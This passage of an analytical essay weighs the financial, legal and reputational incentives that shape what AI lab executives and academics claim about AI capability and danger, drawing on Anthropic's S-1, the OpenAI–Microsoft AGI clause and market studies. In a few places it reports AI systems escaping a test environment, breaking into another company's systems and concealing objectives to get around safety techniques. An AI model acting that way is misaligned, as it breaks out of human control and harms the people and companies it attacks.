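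Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $67 billion, slightly less than the computing bill alone. The company had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it is not about to run out of money. But its plans work only if revenue keeps growing fast, as it acknowledged to investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

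About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or cancel with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company has begun offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Because customers can leave so easily, executives have a strong reason to persuade them that next year's model will be worth waiting for.

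The commitments can also count as evidence that the executives believe their own forecasts. Signing contracts that run to 2045 would be reckless for somebody who privately expected AI to stall. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, because buying too much capacity could leave it unable to pay. Signing the contracts was therefore a costly signal of belief, but the contracts now give the executives a reason to keep sounding confident regardless of what they have learned since.

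Other companies' profits also depend on the labs' reputation. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic, sells Claude to its own customers and owns part of Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake, according to Fortune (2026), and $12.3 billion of that came from marking up the value of its holding after a funding round. An Amazon executive who praises Claude therefore speaks for a company with several financial interests in its success, which a listener would not guess from the job title.

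### OpenAI's listing and the AGI clause

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In September 2026 Sam Altman ruled out doing so that year, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Rogue AI agents had recently broken into websites, and Altman said OpenAI needed to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

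OpenAI may have given up money for safety by delaying its public listing, but it also had ordinary market reasons to wait, so the delay is weak evidence of which mattered more. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, when SpaceX shares jumped after their first sale and then tumbled. By December, OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

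For several years, OpenAI also had an unusual incentive to claim that it had achieved AGI. Under its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A claim about a machine's abilities, usually a matter for researchers, could therefore move a great deal of money from Microsoft to OpenAI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open how many kinds of work count as "most" and which humans the systems must outperform.

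In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but doesn't necessarily track it, since a program of limited ability could pass by selling extremely well, and a far more capable one would fail if it were too expensive for anyone to run.

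OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early, using some impressive model as the milestone (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

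The companies removed the link in April 2026. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the share is 20%. At that rate, OpenAI owes $10 billion on every $50 billion of revenue until it reaches the cap, whether or not anyone thinks it has built AGI.

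While the clause lasted, OpenAI stood to gain by announcing AGI early and Microsoft by denying it, which is a reason to be careful with what either company said about AGI before April 2026. Still, the clause ended without OpenAI declaring AGI. The $100 billion test, and later the panel, would have made a premature declaration hard to defend, which shows how a contract can remove an incentive to exaggerate. The current terms go further, since neither company now gains anything from the other by calling a system AGI.

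### Staff, governments and rules

Executives want to attract researchers as well as investors. Frontier labs compete for a small number of researchers, and a company that seems close to a historic breakthrough can attract people who want to be there when it happens. The more a recruit believes in the company's future, the more its shares are worth to them, and the less cash it has to offer. Both effects give executives a reason to make large claims about what their systems can do.

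Candor about danger can also help executives recruit. Some researchers join a lab to make AI safe, and an executive who dismissed the risks could lose them. Ma reports that an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Executives' warnings may be partly meant for such researchers, though the resignation suggests that warnings alone don't satisfy them.

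Governments both buy AI systems and regulate them. An executive seeking a defense contract gains by presenting a model as powerful and dependable, and perhaps by warning that a rival country will soon have something similar. Executives may also hope to shape the law. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, and asks governments to build on practices the industry is already developing. Critics of the large companies often suspect that such proposals are meant to keep smaller rivals out. If the required tests cost $100 million, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $200 million.

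Microsoft's proposal would exempt start-ups from the tests unless they were training one of the world's most advanced models. The tests would apply mostly to large companies, including OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major shareholder. It is reasonable to suspect Microsoft of trying to shut out competitors, but a rule that covered every model, however weak, would be much better evidence of that.

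### Reasons for executives to play AI down

Most industries that face regulation say that their products are safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) looks back at the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industry interests promoted biased science that cast doubt on the danger and called for more research before anyone acted. Cigarette companies did not try to help their business by warning the public about their product, which suggests that such warnings are not generally good for business.

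Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computing. Casper and colleagues treat this as one of several calls for evidence that could delay regulation. Casado may well be right that some proposed rules are premature. He has a financial interest in AI, as do the executives who warn of disaster, yet he draws the opposite conclusion, so such an interest doesn't by itself predict what someone will say about AI's risks.

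An executive who warns about AI may pay for it in court. In November 2026 several nonprofit groups sued five developers in California to stop them from building more capable systems. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A lawyer advising one of those leaders would presumably have preferred silence. (Saying nothing has its own risks for a company that sells shares, since investors can sue if it hides a serious danger from them.)

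Talk of danger may also scare off customers who can cancel at short notice. A bank that hears a chief executive describe AI agents escaping human control might reasonably hesitate to let such agents near its accounts. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had this kind of audience in mind when it wrote its S-1. He argues that the company played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business, and also understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. He has long worried about AI catastrophe and may expect stronger language than investors are used to. Even so, his view contradicts the usual complaint that Anthropic exaggerates danger to impress investors.

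Executives also risk political retaliation. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. The second ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Although the dispute was about how the military could use a product, not about a forecast of catastrophe, other executives could conclude that talking publicly about the dangers of AI hurts their business with the government.

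Executives usually gain by persuading people that a product works well, so their incentive on capability claims seems fairly clear. Their incentive on risk claims is much less clear, because a warning can bring attention, recruits and a hearing from lawmakers, but also lawsuits, stricter rules and the loss of a contract. The net effect does not appear in any filing, and it probably differs between companies and from year to year.

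### What academics stand to gain

Few professors will ever gain or lose $200 million in a day because a share price moved, but most compete for grants, citations, prizes and good students, and a strong claim can help with all of them. A researcher seeking money to discover drugs with AI has to argue that it might work, and one seeking money to study AI catastrophe has to argue that catastrophe is possible. One who studies discrimination by algorithms needs funders to believe that it is widespread.

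These incentives differ, but fashion can align them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which Abeba Birhane and others recorded the values expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers published between 2008 and 2019. The papers overwhelmingly emphasized system performance over users' rights and ethical principles. A young researcher who wants to publish in that field learns to report that a new method works better than earlier ones.

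Scientific standing matters to executives too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. He has a scientific reputation to protect as well as a company to promote, and a false result could damage both.

Many academics also have financial ties to the industry. In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the influence of large technology companies on AI research with that of tobacco companies on health research. Among the computer science professors they studied at a handful of leading universities, a large majority had at some point taken money or awards from big technology companies or worked for them. The finding predates ChatGPT and covers whole careers, so it includes professors whose only tie was a small grant or an internship long ago. Leading universities also probably attract more company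 money than others do.

A professor who once won a Google fellowship as a student has much less to lose by criticizing Google than one whose laboratory will close without its next Google grant. A useful count of academics' ties to companies would separate past funding from current dependence, and would include the value of free computing and access to models as well as cash.

The amounts on offer are large by university standards. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labor market. An economist who hopes for some of that money may feel awkward concluding that Anthropic's products are useless, because useless products would not displace workers. If the company itself expects large effects, the economist has less reason to avoid alarming findings.

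Lawmakers often cannot see researchers' ties to companies. Casper and colleagues examined a well-known 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of its seventeen authors had company roles that the article did not disclose. They included a vice president for AI research at Meta and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and World Labs. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not identify those affiliations.

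Casper and colleagues call this "a red flag", and it was poor practice, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. They also have their own interest in the debate, since they study AI's risks and argue for regulations that would produce more evidence about them. Their case against the article is strongest where it relies on facts anyone can check, such as who founded which company.

Owning part of a start-up can bring a professor's financial stake much closer to an executive's. A professor who co-founded a company worth $10 billion and holds 1% of it has a stake worth $100 million, regardless of university salary. Dual posts also create dependence. A professor who works two days a week at an AI lab may know more about its systems than any university colleague, but may need the lab's permission to talk about them.

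Even academics who take no money from AI companies may depend on them for access to the models they study. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research across almost all the sciences, has had a budget of about $9 billion a year. Universities cannot train models on this scale, so anyone who wants to study the best ones has to use what the companies make available. Casper and colleagues note that researchers could generally get the code and models behind leading systems before 2020, but that developers have since become much more selective about what they share. A researcher who relies on early access to a new model has a reason to stay on good terms with its maker.

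Books, talks and consulting instead reward having a clear and memorable position. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that machines could escape human control. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton attack exaggerated claims about AI and argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are meaningless. Each book may be right about its main target, but an author known for either position will get invitations to defend it and will find it embarrassing to retract it in a sequel.

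### Reasons for academics to play AI down

Academics may also want AI to be less capable than it is, because it threatens something they have spent years learning to do. Mathematicians now face this threat. In October 2026 Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results produced by AI.

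The survey shows that young mathematicians believe they have something to lose, but not that they play AI down as a result. Most respondents seem to have taken the technology seriously enough to worry about their careers, and that fear could as easily lead them to overestimate the threat as to deny it. People who were already worried may also have been more willing to respond.

Senior academics are perhaps more tempted to deny what AI can do, since their jobs are safe but their reputations may rest on years of doubting the technology. Yet a linguist who has argued for decades that statistical methods cannot capture language might also understand better than anyone where a language model fails. The linguist's career alone doesn't show whether the skepticism comes from pride or knowledge, so it helps to ask for a specific task that the model supposedly can't do.

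Industry funding can also push academics to minimize the dangers of AI while praising its usefulness, as the comparison with tobacco would suggest. Someone with shares in an AI start-up may call the technology transformative in one setting and fears about it speculative in another, which makes them hard to classify as simply for or against hype.

### Whether hype pays in the stock market

All of this assumes that listeners reward strong claims. Economists have tested that assumption on investors, usually by measuring a company's abnormal return around an announcement, which is the change in its share price minus the change they would have expected from the rest of the market.

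In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that changed their names during the internet boom to ones ending in ".com" or otherwise suggesting the internet. These companies earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gains did not depend on how much of a company's business involved the internet, and they did not soon disappear.

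A 2005 study by Cooper, Rau and colleagues found that, after the dot-com crash, share prices rose when companies removed references to the internet from their names. Investors had favored the association in 1999 but turned against it two years later. Whether a company gains by associating itself with a boom therefore depends on the mood of the market, which is another reason an executive's incentive can reverse.

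Lui, Lee and Ngai, in *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* (2022), studied 119 announcements of AI investments by American companies between 2015 and 2019. On the day of the announcement, the companies' shares fell by nearly 2% on average relative to what the overall market's movement predicted. Investors may have thought that the projects would cost more than they earned. News of spending is more sobering than news of a name change, and these announcements came before ChatGPT made AI fashionable.

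*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do or assist, then compared share returns after ChatGPT's release. Shares in the most exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. Those companies did not need to say anything to benefit, because investors were responding to a product they could try. The result is therefore evidence that capability raises share prices, but only weak evidence that claims about capability do.

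Anthropic's share sale doesn't show whether warnings about AI attract investors. The company told investors about catastrophic risks and sold its shares above the expected range of $70 to $78, but its nine-month revenue had also grown about thirteenfold from the same period a year earlier, from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion. Investors could have bought the shares because of the warnings, in spite of them or without reading them.

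### The stakes side by side

The entries below are rough judgments about typical members of each group. "Loss" means what a speaker could lose by making a strong claim about AI's power or danger, even if the claim is true. "Penalty" means what happens to the speaker if people find that the claim was inflated.

| Speaker | Gain | Loss | Speed of checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of a frontier lab | Cheaper capital, share value, recruits, a hearing from lawmakers | Lawsuits, stricter rules, nervous customers, hostile officials | Weeks for products on sale, years for forecasts | Lost customers and lawsuits, but rarely dismissal if founders control the votes |
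| Head of a chip or cloud company | Sales to labs, gains on shares in them | Rules that slow its customers' growth | Every quarter for sales, years for predicted demand | A lower share price, possible dismissal |
| Lab employee | Share value, standing among colleagues | A job or future shares, if the claim embarrasses the employer | Slow when outsiders can't test the system | Damage to reputation, often shared with the company |
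| Professor without company ties | Grants, citations, prizes, press attention | Colleagues' respect, if the claim is unfashionable | Months for a method others can run, years or never for an opinion | Embarrassment, but seldom the loss of a tenured job |
| Professor with company ties | The same, plus shares, fees and computing power | Funding or access, if the claim harms the company | The same, but slower if the company keeps the data | Embarrassment, made worse if the ties were hidden |
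| Independent author or campaigner | Readers, donations, invitations | Supporters who wanted a different message | Slow unless the claim names a task and a date | A smaller audience, if the audience notices |

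## What executives say in public, to investors and over time

Nobody can tell from a company's accounts whether a warning of catastrophe brings in more money than it costs. But if such warnings are a form of advertising, that should affect who makes them and when, and executives' public statements about AI go back far enough to test this.

### The case that danger sells

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it. AI companies need enormous sums of money, and investors expect an extremely powerful technology in return. Saying that AI could end civilization makes it sound that powerful, and people who believe the claim will easily believe that AI can do ordinary tasks such as answering email. Serazio does not accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks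 a warning has this effect, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real and the speaker is sincere.

Anthropic's founders came close to his example in a letter to prospective shareholders. They described building AI as harnessing cognition itself and added that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" (quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay, 2026).

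Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks executives who give these warnings are also claiming that they should be in charge of AI. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), he imagines an executive telling the public that AI "is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which would make a frightened public dependent on the executive's company.

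Warning about danger might also win a company gentler laws. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch looks back to 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that talk of losing control of civilization made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only people who could handle their own creations. The tobacco and nuclear industries had played down their dangers, but Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies did something new by exaggerating future dangers instead of denying present ones.

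All these versions assume that calling a product dangerous makes it sound good, but whether it does depends on the danger. A warning that terrorists could use a model to design a virus does imply that the model is good at biology. But a warning that the model may ignore its instructions implies that it is unreliable, and customers who believe that might not give it access to their email. Altman and Amodei both list loss of control among their main fears, which would be an odd choice if their warnings were meant as advertising.

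AI companies also seem to choose other messages for their television commercials. Serazio studied more than seventy of these ads and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the ads he describes, AI organizes book clubs and writes children's fan letters. The ads are better evidence about customers than about investors, who might still respond to a message that would put off a parent.

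### Who should warn, when and to whom

A calculation with invented numbers shows when warning of catastrophe would raise a company's value. A company will be worth $1,000 billion if its technology transforms the economy and $100 billion if it doesn't. Investors think the two equally likely, so they value the company at $550 billion. When the chief executive warns of catastrophe, investors take it as a sign that the technology is powerful and raise the chance of success to 55%. The company is now worth $595 billion, unless the warning also makes investors fear that a government will shut it down and leave it worthless. If they put the chance of that above 7.6% (45/595), the warning has lowered the company's value.

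Some years later, the company's products are selling well and investors are 90% sure it will succeed. A warning that again closes a tenth of the gap to certainty raises their confidence to 91% and the company's value from $910 billion to $919 billion. The company now loses value if investors see more than a 1% chance of a shutdown. Warnings should therefore appeal most to a company whose technology few people believe in yet, and become less common as its products succeed.

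The chance of human extinction need not lower an AI company's share price, because bonds and gold would also be worthless if everyone died. But warning about extinction can hurt the company, for example by making customers nervous or prompting officials to act.

| How warnings might help a company | Who should warn | When | Who should hear the loudest warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| They raise money | Anyone who profits from belief in AI's power | Before the products prove themselves, and during fundraising | Investors |
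| They win rules that hurt rivals | Labs that already do what the rules would require | While lawmakers are drafting rules | Lawmakers |
| They distract from present harms | Companies that face rules on present harms | While those rules are under debate | Lawmakers and journalists |

### Which companies warn

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival lab, has issued similar warnings for more than a decade.

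The heads of the largest technology companies mostly dismissed fears about advanced AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and in 2023 that AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

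If talk of extinction sold AI, these executives would have had a reason to use it. But an executive can evidently promote AI's power without stressing its danger, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has done. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while Huang compared the technology to a kitchen appliance. By September 2026 he had also described OpenAI's latest public model, GPT-6 Astra, as AGI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

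Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings were bad for business. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone his warnings down. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

These quotations are a selection from what the executives said, and there are exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the same year that humanity could at some point lose control of the technology it was developing. By 2026 Microsoft was asking for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models.

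A defender of the sales-pitch argument can reply that different companies profit from different stories. Microsoft wants AI in every office and Nvidia sells chips to everybody, so both benefit when people are calm about AI. A lab may gain more by presenting itself as the careful builder of something terrifying. This is possible, but the defender would have to give up Serazio's general claim that the most valuable companies need to be selling the most powerful technology imaginable. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI also weakens the reply, because if Altman's warnings had raised OpenAI's value, Nadella would have had a reason to repeat them.

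Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research program on AI at Cambridge, suggested a simpler explanation to Barfield, which is that people who think present techniques are very powerful are more likely to join the companies developing them. He was explaining why labs expect AGI sooner than academics do, but the same selection could explain the warnings. Somebody who founded an AI lab in 2010 or 2015 probably already thought AI would change everything, and people who think that tend to worry about it too. Nadella and Zuckerberg, by contrast, came to AI from companies that already sold other products.

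### Altman's changing tone

Altman's early statements fit the sales-pitch argument fairly well. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's founding, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to sell, but he would soon need money for a nonprofit laboratory, and Musk, who became one of its main early donors, was already known for the same fear. That June, Altman said AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the June remark about eleven years later.

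In 2015 few investors expected much from AI, so by the calculation above, a warning should have benefited the person giving it. But a sincere person could have said the same things. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, had come out the year before, and many people in Altman's circle had read it.

Sam Altman's tone changed once OpenAI had a famous product. In November 2023, six months after signing the statement on extinction, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024 he published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", in which he promised great prosperity and did not mention extinction. The only drawback he specified was a significant change in labor markets. OpenAI was raising money at the time, and on October 2 it announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation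 of $157 billion. Leaving out extinction then would be odd if warnings of danger help to attract investors.

Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have thought investors preferred good news. Either way, the episode counts against the claim that labs frighten people to raise money, but it is compatible with the more cynical claim that OpenAI used the fear while it needed to and dropped it afterward.

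But in 2026 Altman voiced the fear again. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he named loss of human control and the concentration of power in a few hands as the two ways AI could go very badly. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can monitor and control it. That summer, an OpenAI system had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in what he called OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

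By then OpenAI hardly needed to convince anyone that its models were powerful, since an unreleased one had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. On the cynical account, Altman should have stayed cheerful. The break-in explains the change better, though his motive may still have been unflattering. An executive whose agents have just attacked another company may prefer to discuss the dangers of the technology rather than the quality of his own safeguards. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, told journalists that September that the warnings contained marketing and distraction, but also "an attempt to shirk responsibility", according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). Shirking responsibility seems the most plausible motive in OpenAI's case, but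 that is damage control, which a company needs only after something has gone wrong.

### Amodei's changing tone

Amodei was already concerned about AI safety in 2016, five years before his company, Anthropic, existed. That year he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper about how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. By the summer of 2023, the New York Times was calling Anthropic "the White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism".

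Like Altman, Amodei sounded more optimistic in 2024. That October he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay on how good the world could become if AI went well, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, he returned to the risks but warned against thinking about them "in a quasi-religious way".

By September he was much more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Referring to the attack on Hugging Face, he worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He also accused his own industry of understating the risks, saying that "for too long the industry lied" about them, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports.

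Amodei made his most frightening statements when Anthropic was earning more than ever and preparing to sell shares, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company warns less as its products prove themselves. Serazio could reply that a company especially wants to sound powerful when it is selling shares. But the business press treated the talk of extinction as a problem for the sale. When an Anthropic researcher resigned that month with a warning that AI could kill everyone, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said it could complicate the share offering. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a mock list of risk factors in which the company's lawyers worry about putting the word "terminal" in anyone's head.

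Amodei's critics have a better case when they look at the change in his policy. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Anthropic was also a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023, and a company has more reason to welcome a slowdown when it is ahead than when it is behind. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, stresses in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning when Amodei published his essay.

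That lead was less secure than it sounds, because Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Both explanations fit what Amodei has said so far. Choosing between them would be easier if Anthropic fell well behind and he still wanted everyone to slow down.

### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In its October 2026 S-1, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. The phrase "could pose" is less specific than Amodei's estimate, since it is compatible with a chance of one in four or one in a million.

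Anthropic devoted about 94 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, to risk factors. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to Ortutay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote 69,800 words on its risks and Meta wrote 15,600.

The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures is not very good evidence of anything. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words about its own risks, though few people think quantum computers threaten human survival. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Their lawyers have good reason to list everything, because omissions can lead to lawsuits. Many of Anthropic's pages deal with ordinary matters such as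 keeping staff and complying with regulations.

The contents are more informative. Some of the risks flatter the product, such as the possibility that criminals will use Claude to write malware, but others would be bad advertising. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A company that only wanted to look powerful would not need to tell customers this. Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

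Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, partly because of its wording. He found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment (getting models to do what people intend) as an ordinary engineering problem.

Anthropic also seems to have discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, differently with the public and with investors. In September, Amodei had told the public that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The two positions are compatible, since a company may believe it has to do something dangerous because others will do it anyway. But Anthropic emphasized the danger when speaking to the public and the commercial necessity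 when speaking to investors. If fear attracted capital, we would expect the company to have emphasized the danger to investors instead.

This comparison is limited because lawyers edit a filing more heavily than an essay, and any investor could read both. Anthropic was also willing to link power and danger in front of shareholders in the founders' letter. Still, the company seems to have preferred calmer language when it had to describe the same process to the people buying its stock.

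### Warnings and favorable rules

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. This complaint does not depend on whether alarming claims appeal to investors. Amodei wants every frontier lab to admit outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, and give them access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach a similar understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic has already committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Karpf says Amodei generally asks the government to require the kinds of tests and audits that Anthropic does anyway. Complying would therefore cost Anthropic less than it would cost its rivals.

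Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn for similar work at the next desk, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. He points out that banks also have supervisors on the premises, but only because governments require it and can impose large fines.

Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's essay, which is surprising if the plan would mostly hurt Anthropic's rivals, but less so if limits on progress would protect all the leading labs from newcomers. Either way, a company can gain from rules against a real danger, as manufacturers of fire doors do from strict fire codes. Karpf's argument is a reason to read Amodei's proposals closely and perhaps to have someone else write the law, but it doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated.

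In 2024 OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. If OpenAI had been warning about catastrophe to get such a law, it should have supported the bill. Its opposition better fits Kayser-Bril's account, in which companies talk about distant disasters and offer voluntary promises to avoid binding rules.

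But Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing to show that this worked. He notes that policymakers' documents listed no risk of societal collapse as late as 2021, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the wording of the extinction statement by September 2023. But ChatGPT had come out in between and given politicians their own reasons to worry. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept its rules on present uses such as hiring and added duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to water down much of the Act, but he gives no evidence that fear of extinction was the reason.

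*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the premises of the distraction argument. For the argument to succeed, talk of existential risk must increase investment, help executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, let companies steer discussion toward the future, or turn lawmakers' attention to systems that don't exist yet. These effects must also take attention away from present harms.

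Uuk and his colleagues found little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they saw no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They think ChatGPT caused both the investment and much of the worry. Gavin Newsom, the governor who vetoed SB 1047, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. Uuk has a stake in this dispute, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But readers can easily check the weakness he and his colleagues identify, which is that critics who say the warnings drew in the money seldom try to rule out ChatGPT as the cause.

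### How people respond to warnings

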